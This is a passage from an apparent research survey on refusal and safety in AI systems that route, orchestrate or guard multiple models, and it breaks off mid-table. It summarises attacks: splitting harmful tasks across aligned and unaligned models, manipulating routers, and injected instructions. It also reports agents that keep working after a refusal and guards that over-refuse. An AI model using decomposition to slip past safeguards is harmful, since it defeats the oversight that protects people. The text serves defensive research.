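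The routers seem to have sent harmful requests to the weak model because they choose largely by subject. The matrix factorisation router sent GPT-4o all 1,000 simple maths word problems in one set, 539 of 540 easy programming problems and even one-step arithmetic. Kassem and colleagues had chosen such problems because the weak model could handle them equally well. The same router sent GPT-4o only 20% of the writing questions in MT Bench. When the researchers added maths or programming vocabulary to requests on other subjects, about 98% moved to the strong model. Most AdvBench requests are short instructions in ordinary prose, such as to write a tutorial on some crime, so the routers probably handle them as writing tasks.

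Kassem and colleagues suggest that the preference data is the cause instead. Of the 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in the training data, and they describe this resemblance as a possible backdoor. Their results don't indicate that anyone planted those examples, and ordinary votes against refusals could have had the same effect. The evidence is also thin, because the same comparison explained the routing of MT Bench questions poorly and one of its reported counts, 123 out of 73, is impossible.

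A router that chooses by subject will send programming requests to a code specialist, as the developer intends, but it will also send requests for malware there. Code specialists refuse these less reliably than requests for explanations. Kassem and colleagues tested a router that chose among five models. It sent most requests to GPT-4o, but all five were general models.

The matrix factorisation router gives harmful requests some of its lowest scores, so a threshold α low enough to send them to the strong model would also send most harmless requests there. The operator would then lose most of the savings that justified the router.

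### Routers trained to reduce harm

A router can instead learn to estimate the probability that each model in a pool would answer a given request harmfully, then send the request to the model with the lowest estimate. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested such routers in *False Floors*. Their main test used published results from HELM Safety, a collection of safety evaluations, for 44 models on the same 393 harmful requests. They counted a response as harmful if either of two automated judges did.

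The possible gain from routing looks large. The safest single model gave harmful answers to 3.3% of the requests, but for every request at least one of the 44 models gave a harmless response. A router that always picked a harmless model would give no harmful answers, but it would have to predict which model will respond harmlessly using only the text of the request.

Bhatti and Vaddina let the router fall back on each model's average record when its predictions for individual requests were unreliable. The score for model i on request x is

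score_i(x) = λ p_i(x) + (1 − λ) p̄_i

where p_i(x) is the predicted probability of a harmful answer to this request and p̄_i is the average of that prediction over all requests. With λ = 1 the router judges each request separately. With λ = 0 it sends everything to the same model. The researchers set λ using the training data.

A router is only worth having if it does better than a single model used for everything. Evaluations differ in how they pick that single model. LLMRouterBench, a large benchmark for routers, picks the model that performs best on the evaluation data. An operator has to choose before seeing how the models handle future requests, so this comparison gives the single model an advantage it would not have in practice.

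Bhatti and Vaddina compared their router with a model picked in hindsight and with one picked using the training data. They trained on some categories of harm and tested on others, because a safety router will receive kinds of requests that it was not trained on. The table gives the share of harmful answers. The figures for two, three and five models are averages over 200 randomly drawn pools.

| Models in the pool | Best single model in hindsight | Router | Best single model on the training data |
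|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

At every pool size, the router does better than the model an operator could actually have picked, but worse than the model picked in hindsight. The bottom row has a zero because the researchers chose the hindsight model separately for each of five groups of test requests, and in every group at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers.

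The two comparisons differ so much because a model's safety on familiar harms doesn't reliably predict its safety on new ones. In pools of two, the model that looked safer in training was the wrong choice 21% of the time, and a wrong choice raised the share of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points. When the researchers split the requests at random, so that training and test data covered the same categories, the choice was wrong only 6% of the time, and a wrong choice raised the harmful share by about 4 points.

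The router's wins in the table are less impressive than they look, because it rarely split requests between models. In 82% to 91% of cases with the smaller pools, it sent every test request to the same model that the operator would have picked from the training data. With all 44 models, this happened in three of the five test groups. The median difference between the router and that single model was zero at every pool size. When the router chose differently, it still nearly always used one model for every request. Almost all of its average gain came from picking a better single model, which doesn't require a router.

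The router fell back on one model because its predictions were weak. AUROC, a common measure of such predictions, is the probability that a request that draws a harmful answer gets a higher score than one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The router's AUROC was 0.65 on new categories and 0.86 on familiar ones. On familiar categories, it did choose a model for each request, and it beat even the model picked in hindsight by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Routing for safety can therefore work when future harmful requests resemble past ones.

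A router works worst on requests that most models answer harmfully. Bhatti and Vaddina grouped requests by how many of the 44 models answered them harmfully, then tested routers on pools of three models. In the group that most models answered harmfully, sending a request away from the best single model raised the probability of a harmful answer by an average of 33 percentage points. In the easiest group, the increase was less than one point. Some of this difference is expected, because a router has more opportunity to choose badly where harmful answers are common, but the trend remained after they adjusted for that.

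The sizes of these effects depend on the data and the judge. With all 44 models, the router's 3.1-point advantage over the model picked on training data disappears when a GPT model is the only judge of what is harmful. The choice of comparison model mattered much less in most of the six other sets of safety results examined. It made no difference for LLMRouterBench's own best single model when the pool included all 20 models. The tendency to settle on one model was more consistent and held under each judge separately.

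Minimising harm alone can also increase refusals of harmless requests. The least harmful of the 44 models refused them at 1.62 times the median rate. A router scored only on harmful answers will tend to favour such a model, and its results will look better even as it refuses more legitimate questions. To avoid this, developers would need to include over-refusal in the router's objective, or at least measure it.

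Bhatti and Vaddina also looked at AgentDojo, a test in which AI agents use tools to carry out a user's task while reading material that contains instructions planted by someone else. Harm here means following the planted instructions, so the test measures hijacking rather than refusal of user requests. Even a perfect router that picked one model before each task began would reduce harm by at most two percentage points. Little harm was left to remove, because the best setup, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was hijacked in only 0.2% of the scenarios in the main comparison. A real router would gain less, because it sees the user's request but not the planted instructions the agent will read later. This limit does not apply to systems that choose a model again at each step, as an orchestrator can.

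### A filter in front of the router

People can manipulate a router's choice of model through the wording of a request. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that screens each request before it reaches the router and blocks any that seem altered to change the routing.

The filter compares requests in pairs. During training, a small text model learns to predict whether two requests are of the same type (both normal or both altered). In use, the filter pairs each new request with four known normal requests and blocks it if the model classifies at least three of the four pairs as being of different types.

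When Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to judge requests one at a time, it wrongly flagged more than 85% of the normal questions from MMLU and GSM8K. They had trained it on simple, open-ended questions, and it apparently flagged unfamiliar kinds of questions. The version that compares pairs was at least 99% accurate on all four test sets. It takes 0.009 seconds per request, compared with 0.04 to 8 seconds for the routers themselves.

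The paper reports an average false-alarm rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. In a separate test on 11,421 normal but difficult questions, the filter was 96% accurate, so it would block about one in 25 of them. No attackers succeeded when they could see the filter's scores and adjust their wording, but between 26% and 32% of attempts got through when attackers had full access to its internal workings.

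These tests altered only harmless requests, so it is unclear how well the filter would recognise altered requests that are also harmful. A bigger limitation is that the filter detects manipulation, not harm, so there is no reason to expect it to stop a plainly worded harmful request. The matrix factorisation router sent 48 of 50 such requests to the weak model.

### What a router can contribute to refusal

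A router that only picks a model cannot block a harmful request that every model in the system would answer. If at least one model is well aligned, the router can send many harmful requests to that model instead of an unaligned specialist. To do this, it needs a way to recognise harm, which a router trained only on preferences and cost does not have.

One way to add this is to put a guard model in front of the router. Bhatti and Vaddina describe vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source system that checks requests for jailbreaks and private information before choosing a model. Depending on its settings, it can block a flagged request or steer it to a particular model. If the flagged requests go to an aligned model and the rest go to a specialist, then

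share answered = u × a_spec + (1 − u) × a_al

where u is the share of harmful requests that the guard misses, a_spec is the specialist's answer rate on those and a_al is the aligned model's answer rate on the ones that the guard flags. If the system blocks flagged requests instead, the second term is zero. Blocking therefore always lets through at least as few harmful requests as rerouting does.

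The difference between blocking flagged requests and rerouting them to the aligned model may be small. In Karne's test, described in the first section, Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the harmful requests, and the aligned model answered only about 5% of the flagged requests. Suppose a code specialist receives 1,000 harmful requests and would answer 80% of them. Without any checks, it would give 800 harmful answers. With the same guard and aligned model as in Karne's test, blocking flagged requests would leave about 184 harmful answers, and rerouting them would leave about 223. These totals combine figures from different settings, so they are only an illustration.

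The overlap in what guards and aligned models miss weakens a filter placed in front of an aligned model, but it does less damage in a router. The aligned model would have answered many of the harmful requests that the guard misses, so sending them to the specialist adds fewer harmful answers than the guard's miss rate suggests.

Rerouting is also better than blocking for users whose harmless requests the guard flags by mistake. A programmer with a legitimate question about malware would still get an answer from a general model, though perhaps a less expert one.

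## An orchestrator that calls specialists as tools

An orchestrator splits a request into sub-tasks and stays in control until the end, whereas a router passes the whole request to one model and plays no further part in the answer. The orchestrator can therefore refuse at two points where a router can't, before it delegates anything and before it passes on the result. The specialists are in a weaker position to refuse, because each may receive only a fragment of the request.

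*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that NVIDIA developed with the University of Hong Kong by training Qwen3-8B, a small general chat model. Its tools include web search, a code interpreter, general models such as GPT-5, and three specialists: two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math and one of Qwen2.5-Coder. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the system scored 37.1%. GPT-5 with search and a code interpreter scored 35.1% at about three times the cost.

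Su and colleagues also tested the orchestrator with models it had not been trained with. One was DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, the maths specialist that refused only 11.5% of harmful requests in the tests by Chawla and colleagues.

### One turn, step by step

The orchestrator works in turns, up to a limit of 50. In each turn:

1. The orchestrator starts with the user's request, any stated preferences, a list of tools and the results of earlier calls. The list gives each tool's name, a description and the parameters it accepts.
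2. It writes out its reasoning about what to do next.
3. It chooses a tool and fills in the parameters. For a specialist, these would include a question or an instruction.
4. The surrounding software runs the call.
5. The software adds the result to the orchestrator's context, in the position of a message from the user, and the next turn begins.

The version of *ToolOrchestra* submitted to ICLR 2026 illustrates this with a question from graph theory. The user asks for the Alon–Tarsi number of a particular graph and wants to keep costs down. The orchestrator first looks up what an Alon–Tarsi number is, then sends out a request for an upper bound on the number for graphs of that general type. The second call, as shown, leaves out the particular graph and the user's wish to save money.

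A specialist called this way receives the sub-question, but not the conversation, the orchestrator's reasoning or the other tools' results unless the orchestrator includes them in the call. Su and colleagues do not list each tool's parameters, so some calls may contain more than the sub-question, perhaps even the full request.

The trained orchestrator rarely used the specialists in the main tests. It averaged about eight calls per problem, including 0.2 to the code specialist, 0.1 to the smaller maths specialist and almost none to the larger maths specialist. When Llama-3.3-70B acted as orchestrator with the same tools, it called the larger maths specialist 1.4 times per problem. The share of work that reaches an unaligned specialist therefore depends on the orchestrator as well as the requests.

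### What the orchestrator learns to do

Su and colleagues trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or reward, for an attempt τ is

R(τ) = P · M(τ) if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

M(τ) is a list of measurements of an attempt: how many times it used each tool, whether its answer was correct, how much it cost and how long it took. Cost and time count negatively. The researchers rescale each measurement from 0 to 1 across the attempts in a batch. P lists the user's preferences as weights, also between 0 and 1. A user who cares only about accuracy has a weight of 1 for correctness and 0 for everything else, while a user who wants a particular tool has a high weight for that tool.

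The reward thus covers correctness, cost, speed and user preference, but not harm. A refusal scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. If another attempt at the same task succeeds, training makes the refusal less likely. The direct effect may be small, because the training tasks appear to be harmless. They include about 4,000 synthetic tasks in ten domains such as finance, medicine and rail travel. But Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal too.

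The cost and time terms also discourage safety checks. If a guard model were among the tools, each call would add cost and delay without making the answer more correct. Only a user preference for the guard could offset this.

Su and colleagues found that their orchestrator followed users' preferences about tools better than GPT-5 did. This helps someone who wants to keep confidential data on their own server, but a user with a harmful request could also ask for the specialist that refuses least.

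In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) later used a similar reward to train ParaManager, a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator. They rewarded accuracy, correct formatting, diversity and efficiency. The diversity term includes a bonus for making enough calls in parallel, so training directly encourages the orchestrator to divide up the work. The models that carry out sub-tasks, called sub-agents, work in isolation from each other. Yuan and colleagues isolated them to keep irrelevant text out of each sub-agent's context and to stop errors from spreading.

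### The published safety evidence for ToolOrchestra

Su and colleagues evaluated the orchestrator on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam; FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles; and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. They also tested it with unfamiliar tools, different prices and stated user preferences. None of these tests measures refusal of harmful requests. The paper reports no refusal rate for the orchestrator, alone or with its tools, and doesn't compare its refusals with those of Qwen3-8B before the training.

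The ICLR submission's ethics statement mentions misuse as a possible concern. It presents training that takes user preferences into account as the safeguard, but this doesn't help when the user is the one misusing the system. The statement also claims that the system adds no privacy or security risks "beyond those already present in the underlying models and APIs".

NVIDIA's model card, *Nemotron Orchestrator 8B*, contains capability results but no safety results. In it, NVIDIA limits the model to research and development, and asks developers to make sure that the model suits their use and to address unforeseen misuse. Anyone who builds a product on the model would have to measure refusal themselves.

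### Why a specialist may not recognise a harmful sub-task

The two users described earlier both want a program that encrypts files, one to protect a backup and the other to extort money from a hospital. An orchestrator could send the code specialist the same sub-task in both cases, to write a program that encrypts every file in a folder with a password. The specialist can't tell the users apart from that text, so if it refuses the sub-task with probability p, it refuses the legitimate user and the extortionist equally often. More harmlessness training can raise p, but it can't raise it for the extortionist alone.

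Real sub-tasks usually keep some trace of their purpose, such as a file name or a suspicious detail, so an aligned specialist may still refuse some of them. But it will tend to refuse less often as part of the system than when it sees complete requests, so the accounting in the first section requires its answer rate on the sub-tasks the orchestrator actually writes.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early demonstration without an orchestrator. They observed that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful part. A capable aligned model will do the hard part because that part is harmless, and a weaker model that rarely refuses can do the rest. In some experiments a person chose how to divide the task, and in others the weaker model did.

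The table shows some of the results. Each single-model figure is the better of two attempts, one where the model was given the whole task and one where the task was split and the same model did every part. This comparison separates the effect of combining models from the effect of splitting the task.

| Harmful task | Aligned model | Weaker model | Aligned model alone | Weaker model alone | Combined |
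|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | 0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral 7B | 0% | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts | Claude 3 Opus | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.5% | 10.8% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0% | 2% | 30% |

On their own, the aligned models failed mostly because they refused, and the weaker models mostly because they lacked the skill. The first row is the clearest case, since neither model could do much alone. Mistral 7B was hardly safe by itself, since it succeeded on about a quarter of the coding tasks, but the combination doubled its success rate.

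Claude 3 Opus wrote most of the tasks involving code and GPT-4 judged the results, so the rates are approximate. The models are also old, but Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose when they replaced either model with a more capable one, which suggests that newer models would not remove the problem.

These results contradict the claim that combining models adds no risk beyond the risks of the models themselves. They apply to orchestrators, except that in the experiments the aligned model received only harmless tasks, and the weaker model alone received the harmful aim. An orchestrator receives the whole request before splitting it, so it can refuse if the request reveals the harm and the orchestrator has kept its harmlessness training.

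### Which component refuses in practice

In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) measured where refusals happen in systems of this kind. They built systems with three frameworks (LangGraph, Microsoft's Magentic-One and OpenAI's Agents SDK) and used GPT-4o in every role. GPT-4.1 then read the record of each run and identified the component whose refusal had stopped it.

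The table shows results for three sets of harmful tasks. AgentHarm contains openly harmful requests for agents with tools, SafeArena contains harmful tasks on copies of real websites, and RedCode tests whether agents will run risky code. "Planner" here means the orchestrator or a separate planning step before it. The rows don't add up to 100% because some runs ended in errors or continued despite a refusal.

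| Test set | Framework | Planner stopped the task | Sub-agent stopped the task | No component refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Magentic-One | 3.5% | 52.0% | 26.8% |
| AgentHarm | LangGraph | 78.7% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| AgentHarm | OpenAI Agents | 87.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% |
| SafeArena | Magentic-One | 3.1% | 30.5% | 66.4% |
| SafeArena | LangGraph | 52.4% | 15.6% | 30.4% |
| RedCode | Magentic-One | 3.3% | 9.0% | 79.4% |
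| RedCode | LangGraph | 4.3% | 13.6% | 80.7% |

The same model refused at different points depending on the software around it. In LangGraph and OpenAI's framework, the planner stopped most of the openly harmful AgentHarm tasks before any sub-agent saw them. In Magentic-One, the planner often declined to write a plan, but the software had no instruction to stop and called the next agent, which usually refused. For most RedCode tasks, no agent refused at any stage.

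Arora and colleagues attribute part of Magentic-One's result on SafeArena to the size of its sub-tasks. Magentic-One's orchestrator gives the web-browsing agent one action at a time, such as opening a page or clicking a button, while LangGraph's orchestrator assigns larger tasks. In one example, the user wanted to create an online forum for attacking a film actor. The browsing agent refused when LangGraph gave it the entire task, but carried out the steps when Magentic-One assigned them one at a time.

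The totals only weakly support this explanation. Sub-agents in both frameworks stopped about a third of the SafeArena tasks that got past the planner. This comparison is slightly biased against LangGraph, because its planner had already removed the more obvious half of the tasks and left its sub-agents with harder ones. Still, the planner accounts for most of the difference between the two frameworks.

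Planners refused much less when Arora and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. On AgentHarm, the share of tasks that the planner stopped fell from 78.7% to 42.5% in LangGraph and from 87.4% to 5.5% in OpenAI's framework. Sub-agents made up for much of this drop, and in Magentic-One they stopped 82% of the tasks. They did not make up for it on RedCode, where 99% of the Magentic-One runs and 90% of the LangGraph runs had no refusal from any component.

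NVIDIA argues that small models can do an orchestrator's job if developers tune them for it, and the benchmark results support that as far as capability goes. But if the small orchestrator in a system like ToolOrchestra rarely refuses harmful requests, the system relies on its sub-agents to refuse them. In the AgentHarm test, the sub-agents ran on the same general chat model and could still refuse. Unaligned specialists in their place would have let many more of those tasks through.

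Systems that delegate sometimes completed fewer harmful tasks than a single agent. A single GPT-4o agent fully completed 57% of the AgentHarm tasks, compared with 29% for Magentic-One and 19% for LangGraph. The single agent also completed more than either system on SafeArena. On RedCode it completed 63%, more than LangGraph (53%) but less than Magentic-One (84%). Completion depends on skill as well as willingness, but on AgentHarm the single agent also refused less often. This may be because writing a plan first makes an openly harmful aim easier to notice.

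### When the harm is not in the request

Delegation does much more damage when the harm only becomes apparent during the work. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. Every instruction sounds harmless, but carrying it out leads to harm, for example when an email attachment contains malware or a document to be forwarded contains passwords. An attack counted as successful if the agent did the harmful thing in at least one of three runs.

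The tests covered models alone and inside CoAct-1, a system in which an orchestrator writes sub-tasks and an operator carries them out on the screen. One operator, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, specializes in using computer interfaces and refused no tasks when it worked alone. The tests therefore include the combination that matters most here, an aligned orchestrator with an unaligned specialist. The overall rates below are derived from the results for each category of harm.

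| Orchestrator | Operator | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.0% |
| None | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 92.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 83.3% |

Alone, the aligned model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did noticeably less harm than the unaligned one, but the difference disappeared when each worked under GPT-5. Claude's harmlessness training had almost no effect on the outcome once the model worked from another model's sub-tasks. This is consistent with the run records for CoAct-1, where the orchestrator made nearly all of the refusals, before delegating anything, and the operator made very few.

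The last row is harder to explain because, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the orchestrator, the system did less harm with the unaligned operator than with the aligned one. Malware tasks accounted for more than half of the difference. The success rates alone don't show whether the orchestrator refused more of these tasks or the operator failed at more of them.

Ding and colleagues then tested whether the sub-tasks themselves accounted for the lack of refusals. They took 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused on its own but the system with GPT-5 as orchestrator had not. The attack success rate was 27.9% when they gave Claude the original instruction again, and 79.1% when they instead gave it all of the orchestrator's sub-tasks in one list. When they asked Claude to infer the user's aim from the list and used its reconstruction as the instruction, the rate was 86.1%.

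The researchers conclude that splitting a task hides the user's intent, and that the model can't recover it even from the complete set of sub-tasks. A second cause may be that a list of sub-tasks can spell out a risky step, such as running an attached script, that the original instruction left up to the model. A model may follow explicit steps with less scrutiny. The gap is also larger than it would be for tasks in general, because the researchers selected tasks on which the system had failed and the single model had not.

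These rates are not refusal rates for harmful requests. When Ding and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state the harmful aim openly, attack success fell substantially. This and the AgentHarm results suggest that an aligned orchestrator stops many openly harmful requests. If the orchestrator misses the harm, the models it calls are unlikely to catch it.

### A design that separates deciding from writing

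Some developers restrict what each model in the system can do. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Airbnb's customer-support assistant, which handles millions of conversations a month. A single model used to decide what to do and write the reply, but the new version divides these jobs between two models.

The orchestrator, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-235B, outputs only structured decisions and does not write to the customer. In up to three steps, it can look up information, select a booking or an action such as a cancellation, escalate the conversation to a person, or request a reply. A smaller model, the generator, writes the reply from information that the orchestrator and the surrounding software have assembled. The generator cannot choose a new action, look anything up or escalate.

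Three components can therefore keep a request from getting an ordinary answer. Safety checks screen the message before it reaches the orchestrator, the orchestrator can escalate the request, and further checks examine the generator's reply for unsupported actions and risky wording before the customer sees it. The generator writes free text, so it could presumably still word a polite refusal, but it cannot hand the case to someone else.

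The separation made the system's decisions easier to control. Zhao and colleagues replayed real conversations through the old and new versions. In 2.14% of its replies, the old version referred to actions that did not exist. The new one never did, because the software rejects any action that the orchestrator did not select. In a small live trial, the share of replies that handed a customer to a person fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, and the share that only suggested doing so fell from 9.6% to 2.5%. The writing got somewhat worse, with more repetition and lower style scores.

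Their main comparison measures the quality of support, not refusal of harmful requests. The design should limit what an unaligned writing model can do, because it couldn't issue a refund or cancel a booking on its own. The design offers less protection when the text itself is dangerous. A code specialist that can't choose actions can still write malware if the orchestrator sends it that request.

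Airbnb's developers tried giving the generator only the sources it needed to cite. This shortened the input, but the generator then lacked information such as why an action was unavailable. To fix the incoherent replies, they went back to including more of the orchestrator's working state. The delegation experiments had a different problem, but both problems arose because the model doing the work had too little of the background.

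### Design rules for orchestrators

The evidence favours judging the whole request before splitting it. Ding and colleagues tested something close to this by changing the size of the sub-tasks. They gave 80 tasks to CoAct-1, with the same total number of steps each time. The orchestrator refused five tasks when each sub-task could take at most two steps, and 15 when it had to describe the whole job as a single sub-task. With the single sub-task, it also sometimes rewrote a risky job into a safer one, which it never did with the smallest sub-tasks. Describing the whole job evidently made the danger easier to notice, although the orchestrator still failed to refuse 65 of the 80 tasks. Judging the complete request separately, before any planning, might work better, but the experiment did not test this.

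Such a judgement only helps if the system acts on it, and in tests by Arora and colleagues, systems often failed to do so. One test set adds malicious instructions to an ordinary request. With OpenAI's framework, the planner objected in 58% of these cases, but the run continued anyway in three-quarters of them. On RedCode, Magentic-One continued after a sub-agent's refusal in 4.7% of runs, sometimes by giving the work to a different agent. The software should therefore end the task after a refusal, without depending on another model to respect it. Like any added check, this increases over-refusal.

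A second rule is to pass the purpose along with the sub-task. In the closest test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did far less harm when given the original instruction than when given the list of sub-tasks. This supports giving sub-agents the user's own words and suggests that a longer list of steps is no substitute. But the model received either the instruction or the list, never both, so the experiment doesn't establish what happens when a model receives a sub-task together with the original request. The extra context may also reduce performance, since ParaManager's developers isolate sub-agents to improve it.

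If the orchestrator passes on the purpose of a sub-task, this can help only if the specialist has some harmlessness training. An unaligned maths or code model would probably complete the sub-task with or without this information. Even an aligned specialist can be misled, because a user may lie about the purpose.

For unaligned specialists, a third rule matters more: their output should reach the user only through an aligned component. That component needs the original request as well as the output, or it faces the same problem as a specialist given only a fragment. ParaManager already has a component in the right place, a separate model that the training leaves unchanged. It reads the user's question and the full record of the work, then writes the final answer. Yuan and colleagues use it to improve answers and do not report whether it refuses harmful requests. None of the other experiments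 isolates the effect of this rule either, so the rule rests on reasoning alone.

The rule also needs to cover actions. When a specialist runs code, sends an email or operates a browser, the harm may be done before anyone writes a reply. Arora and colleagues list this among the ways a refusal can fail, with one agent objecting after another has already completed the harmful step. In such a system, an aligned component has to approve each consequential action before it happens.

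## A guardrail service around every model

An orchestrator can miss a harmful request, and the software around it may continue after a model has refused. A guardrail service is a separate program that checks the text passing between users and a model. It sends each request and each answer to one or more classifiers and blocks any text that a classifier flags.

*Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem, 2025) describes a service of this kind. The software company Red Hat developed it with IBM Research for organisations that run open models themselves. The service only passes text between the user, the model and the classifiers, known here as detectors. It doesn't plan tasks or write answers, so despite its name it isn't an orchestrator in the sense used so far.

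### The path of a request

Suppose an operator has connected a chat model and a detector for hateful and profane language. A request to the service contains the user's message, the name of the model and two lists of detectors, one for the input and one for the output. The service sends the message to the input detectors. If one of them flags it, the message never reaches the model and the user gets a warning. Otherwise the model writes an answer, which the service sends to the output detectors. If one of them flags the answer, the user gets only a warning. Otherwise the user gets the answer.

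Red Hat's *Using FMS Guardrails for AI safety* shows the service's replies to a request to swear a lot. With the detectors off, the model wrote a short refusal. With them on, the service returned a warning to remove the unsuitable input and try again, with no model text and zero tokens used. Only the second reply would have been the same with an unaligned model.

The documentation is less consistent about flagged answers. Misiura and colleagues write that the user gets no results from the model. Alauda's *AI Guardrails for LLM safety*, which covers the same service on another company's platform, describes a response containing the model's reply along with the detections and warnings. If a flagged answer comes back in that form, the application has to withhold it from the user. An operator would need to test which of these happens before relying on the output check.

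The detectors alone determine what the service refuses. The built-in ones match fixed patterns such as credit card numbers and email addresses. Others are text classifiers, such as a small IBM model for hateful and profane language. None of these would flag a politely worded request for ransomware, so the operator has to add a guard model that recognises harmful requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one such guard model, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, wrote a substantive answer instead of a verdict in 11.1% of its responses. A service should therefore block the text whenever a guard fails to return a clear verdict.

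The service also protects only the traffic that passes through it with detectors switched on. In the version described above, the sender of each request chooses the detectors and can choose none. An operator can set up fixed routes instead, but the sample configuration in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails* includes a "passthrough" route without detectors. Each configuration covers a single model, so a system with a chat model and three specialists would need four. Another option is a shared proxy, which forwards requests to many models. LiteLLM's *IBM Guardrails* explains how to run IBM's detectors in such a proxy before the model call, with blocking as the default.

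### The same filter around aligned and unaligned models

Detectors work on text and don't need a model's weights or training data, so an operator can put the same service around an aligned chat model and an unaligned maths specialist without retraining either. A flagged request gets the same warning from both. This is an advantage over the repair methods for specialists, which need an aligned ancestor or new training.

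The two systems are still not equally safe. In Karne's test, the aligned model and Llama Guard 3 together let through 46 of 647 harmful requests. The guard alone missed 23% of the set, so a hypothetical unaligned model that answered every request would have given about 149 harmful answers behind it, roughly three times as many. This gap would remain even though the guard would have stopped about 500 of the unaligned model's answers, compared with 25 of the aligned model's.

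The guard's published miss rate is also more reliable for an unaligned model than for an aligned one, because an unaligned model refuses almost nothing and so barely changes the mix of requests.

### What filters did for one unaligned model

Chawla and colleagues compared four simple protections on the base model Llama-3.1-8B. One was a system prompt with a safety instruction. Another started each response with the words of a refusal and let the model continue. The other two used Llama Guard, one to check the request and the other to check the answer. The table shows the share of responses that contained a refusal phrase. The last two columns show over-refusal, measured on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

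| Protection | HarmBench | AdvBench | Sorry-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | JailbreakBench (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 17.5% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Safety prompt | 10.2% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 10.0% |
| Forced refusal opening | 82.0% | 97.7% | 63.0% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard on the request | 98.2% | 99.4% | 85.5% | 34.5% | 38.0% |
| Llama Guard on the answer | 98.2% | 99.4% | 83.4% | 34.6% | 39.0% |

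The safety prompt made the model refuse less on two of the harmful sets and more on the third, with no improvement on average. This is unsurprising for a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions and may treat the prompt as more text to continue. The result is weak evidence about instruction-tuned specialists.

The forced opening worked much better, but its over-refusal figures are puzzling. If every response opens with a refusal, harmless requests should also count as refused, yet only 24% to 29% did. The figures would make sense if the phrase count covered only the text after the forced words. In that case, users would see far more unwanted refusals than the table shows. The method may also work less well on DeepSeek-Math, which can give the harmful answer even after opening with a refusal.

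Llama Guard stopped nearly all of the HarmBench and AdvBench requests but also refused more than a third of the harmless ones. Without the guard, the model's responses already contained refusal phrases for about a tenth of the harmless requests, so the guard added 24 to 29 percentage points to the refusal rate. Both harmless sets consist of requests chosen to look dangerous, so ordinary traffic would trigger fewer false alarms. But Chawla and colleagues point out that drug names, financial instruments and exploit syntax tend to trigger guards, and legitimate users of medical, finance and code specialists write about these all the time.

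Checking the answer instead of the request made almost no difference. The largest gap was on a set of 62 harmful requests that come with background text, where the answer check refused all 62 and the request check missed three. Many of the unprotected model's responses were too incoherent to do harm, but Llama Guard blocked nearly all of them anyway. It normally reads an answer together with the request, and here the request seems to have largely determined the verdict. If so, running both checks with the same guard would add little protection against harmful requests that it fails to recognise.

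Both filters made responses roughly four to six times slower, but Chawla and colleagues ran them in the same set-up as AlignBeam, which generates three candidate answers for each request. A service that generates only one answer should slow down much less.

### One guard or several

A single guard model usually covers everything from hate speech to cyberattacks. To test whether this works, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) assembled GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 labelled samples from nine existing datasets, in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. The samples include single requests, conversations and records of agents' actions. Three language models labelled each as safe or as violating one or more of 15 categories. Their labels matched completely on 20,133 samples, and human annotators decided the other 12,327.

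Mo and colleagues also built RouteGuard, which splits the work among five small guards, one each for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router sends each sample to one or more of these guards, or to none if it looks harmless. The system reports every violation the chosen guards find.

The table compares RouteGuard with single guards, before and after fine-tuning on GuardZoo. The category score is an F1 score averaged over the categories, so it is high only if a guard finds most violations of each kind and raises few false alarms. The last two columns show results on two datasets not used in training.

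| Guard | Safe or unsafe, accuracy | Category score | Accuracy, new datasets | Category score, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, unmodified | 70.0% | 3.9 | – | – |
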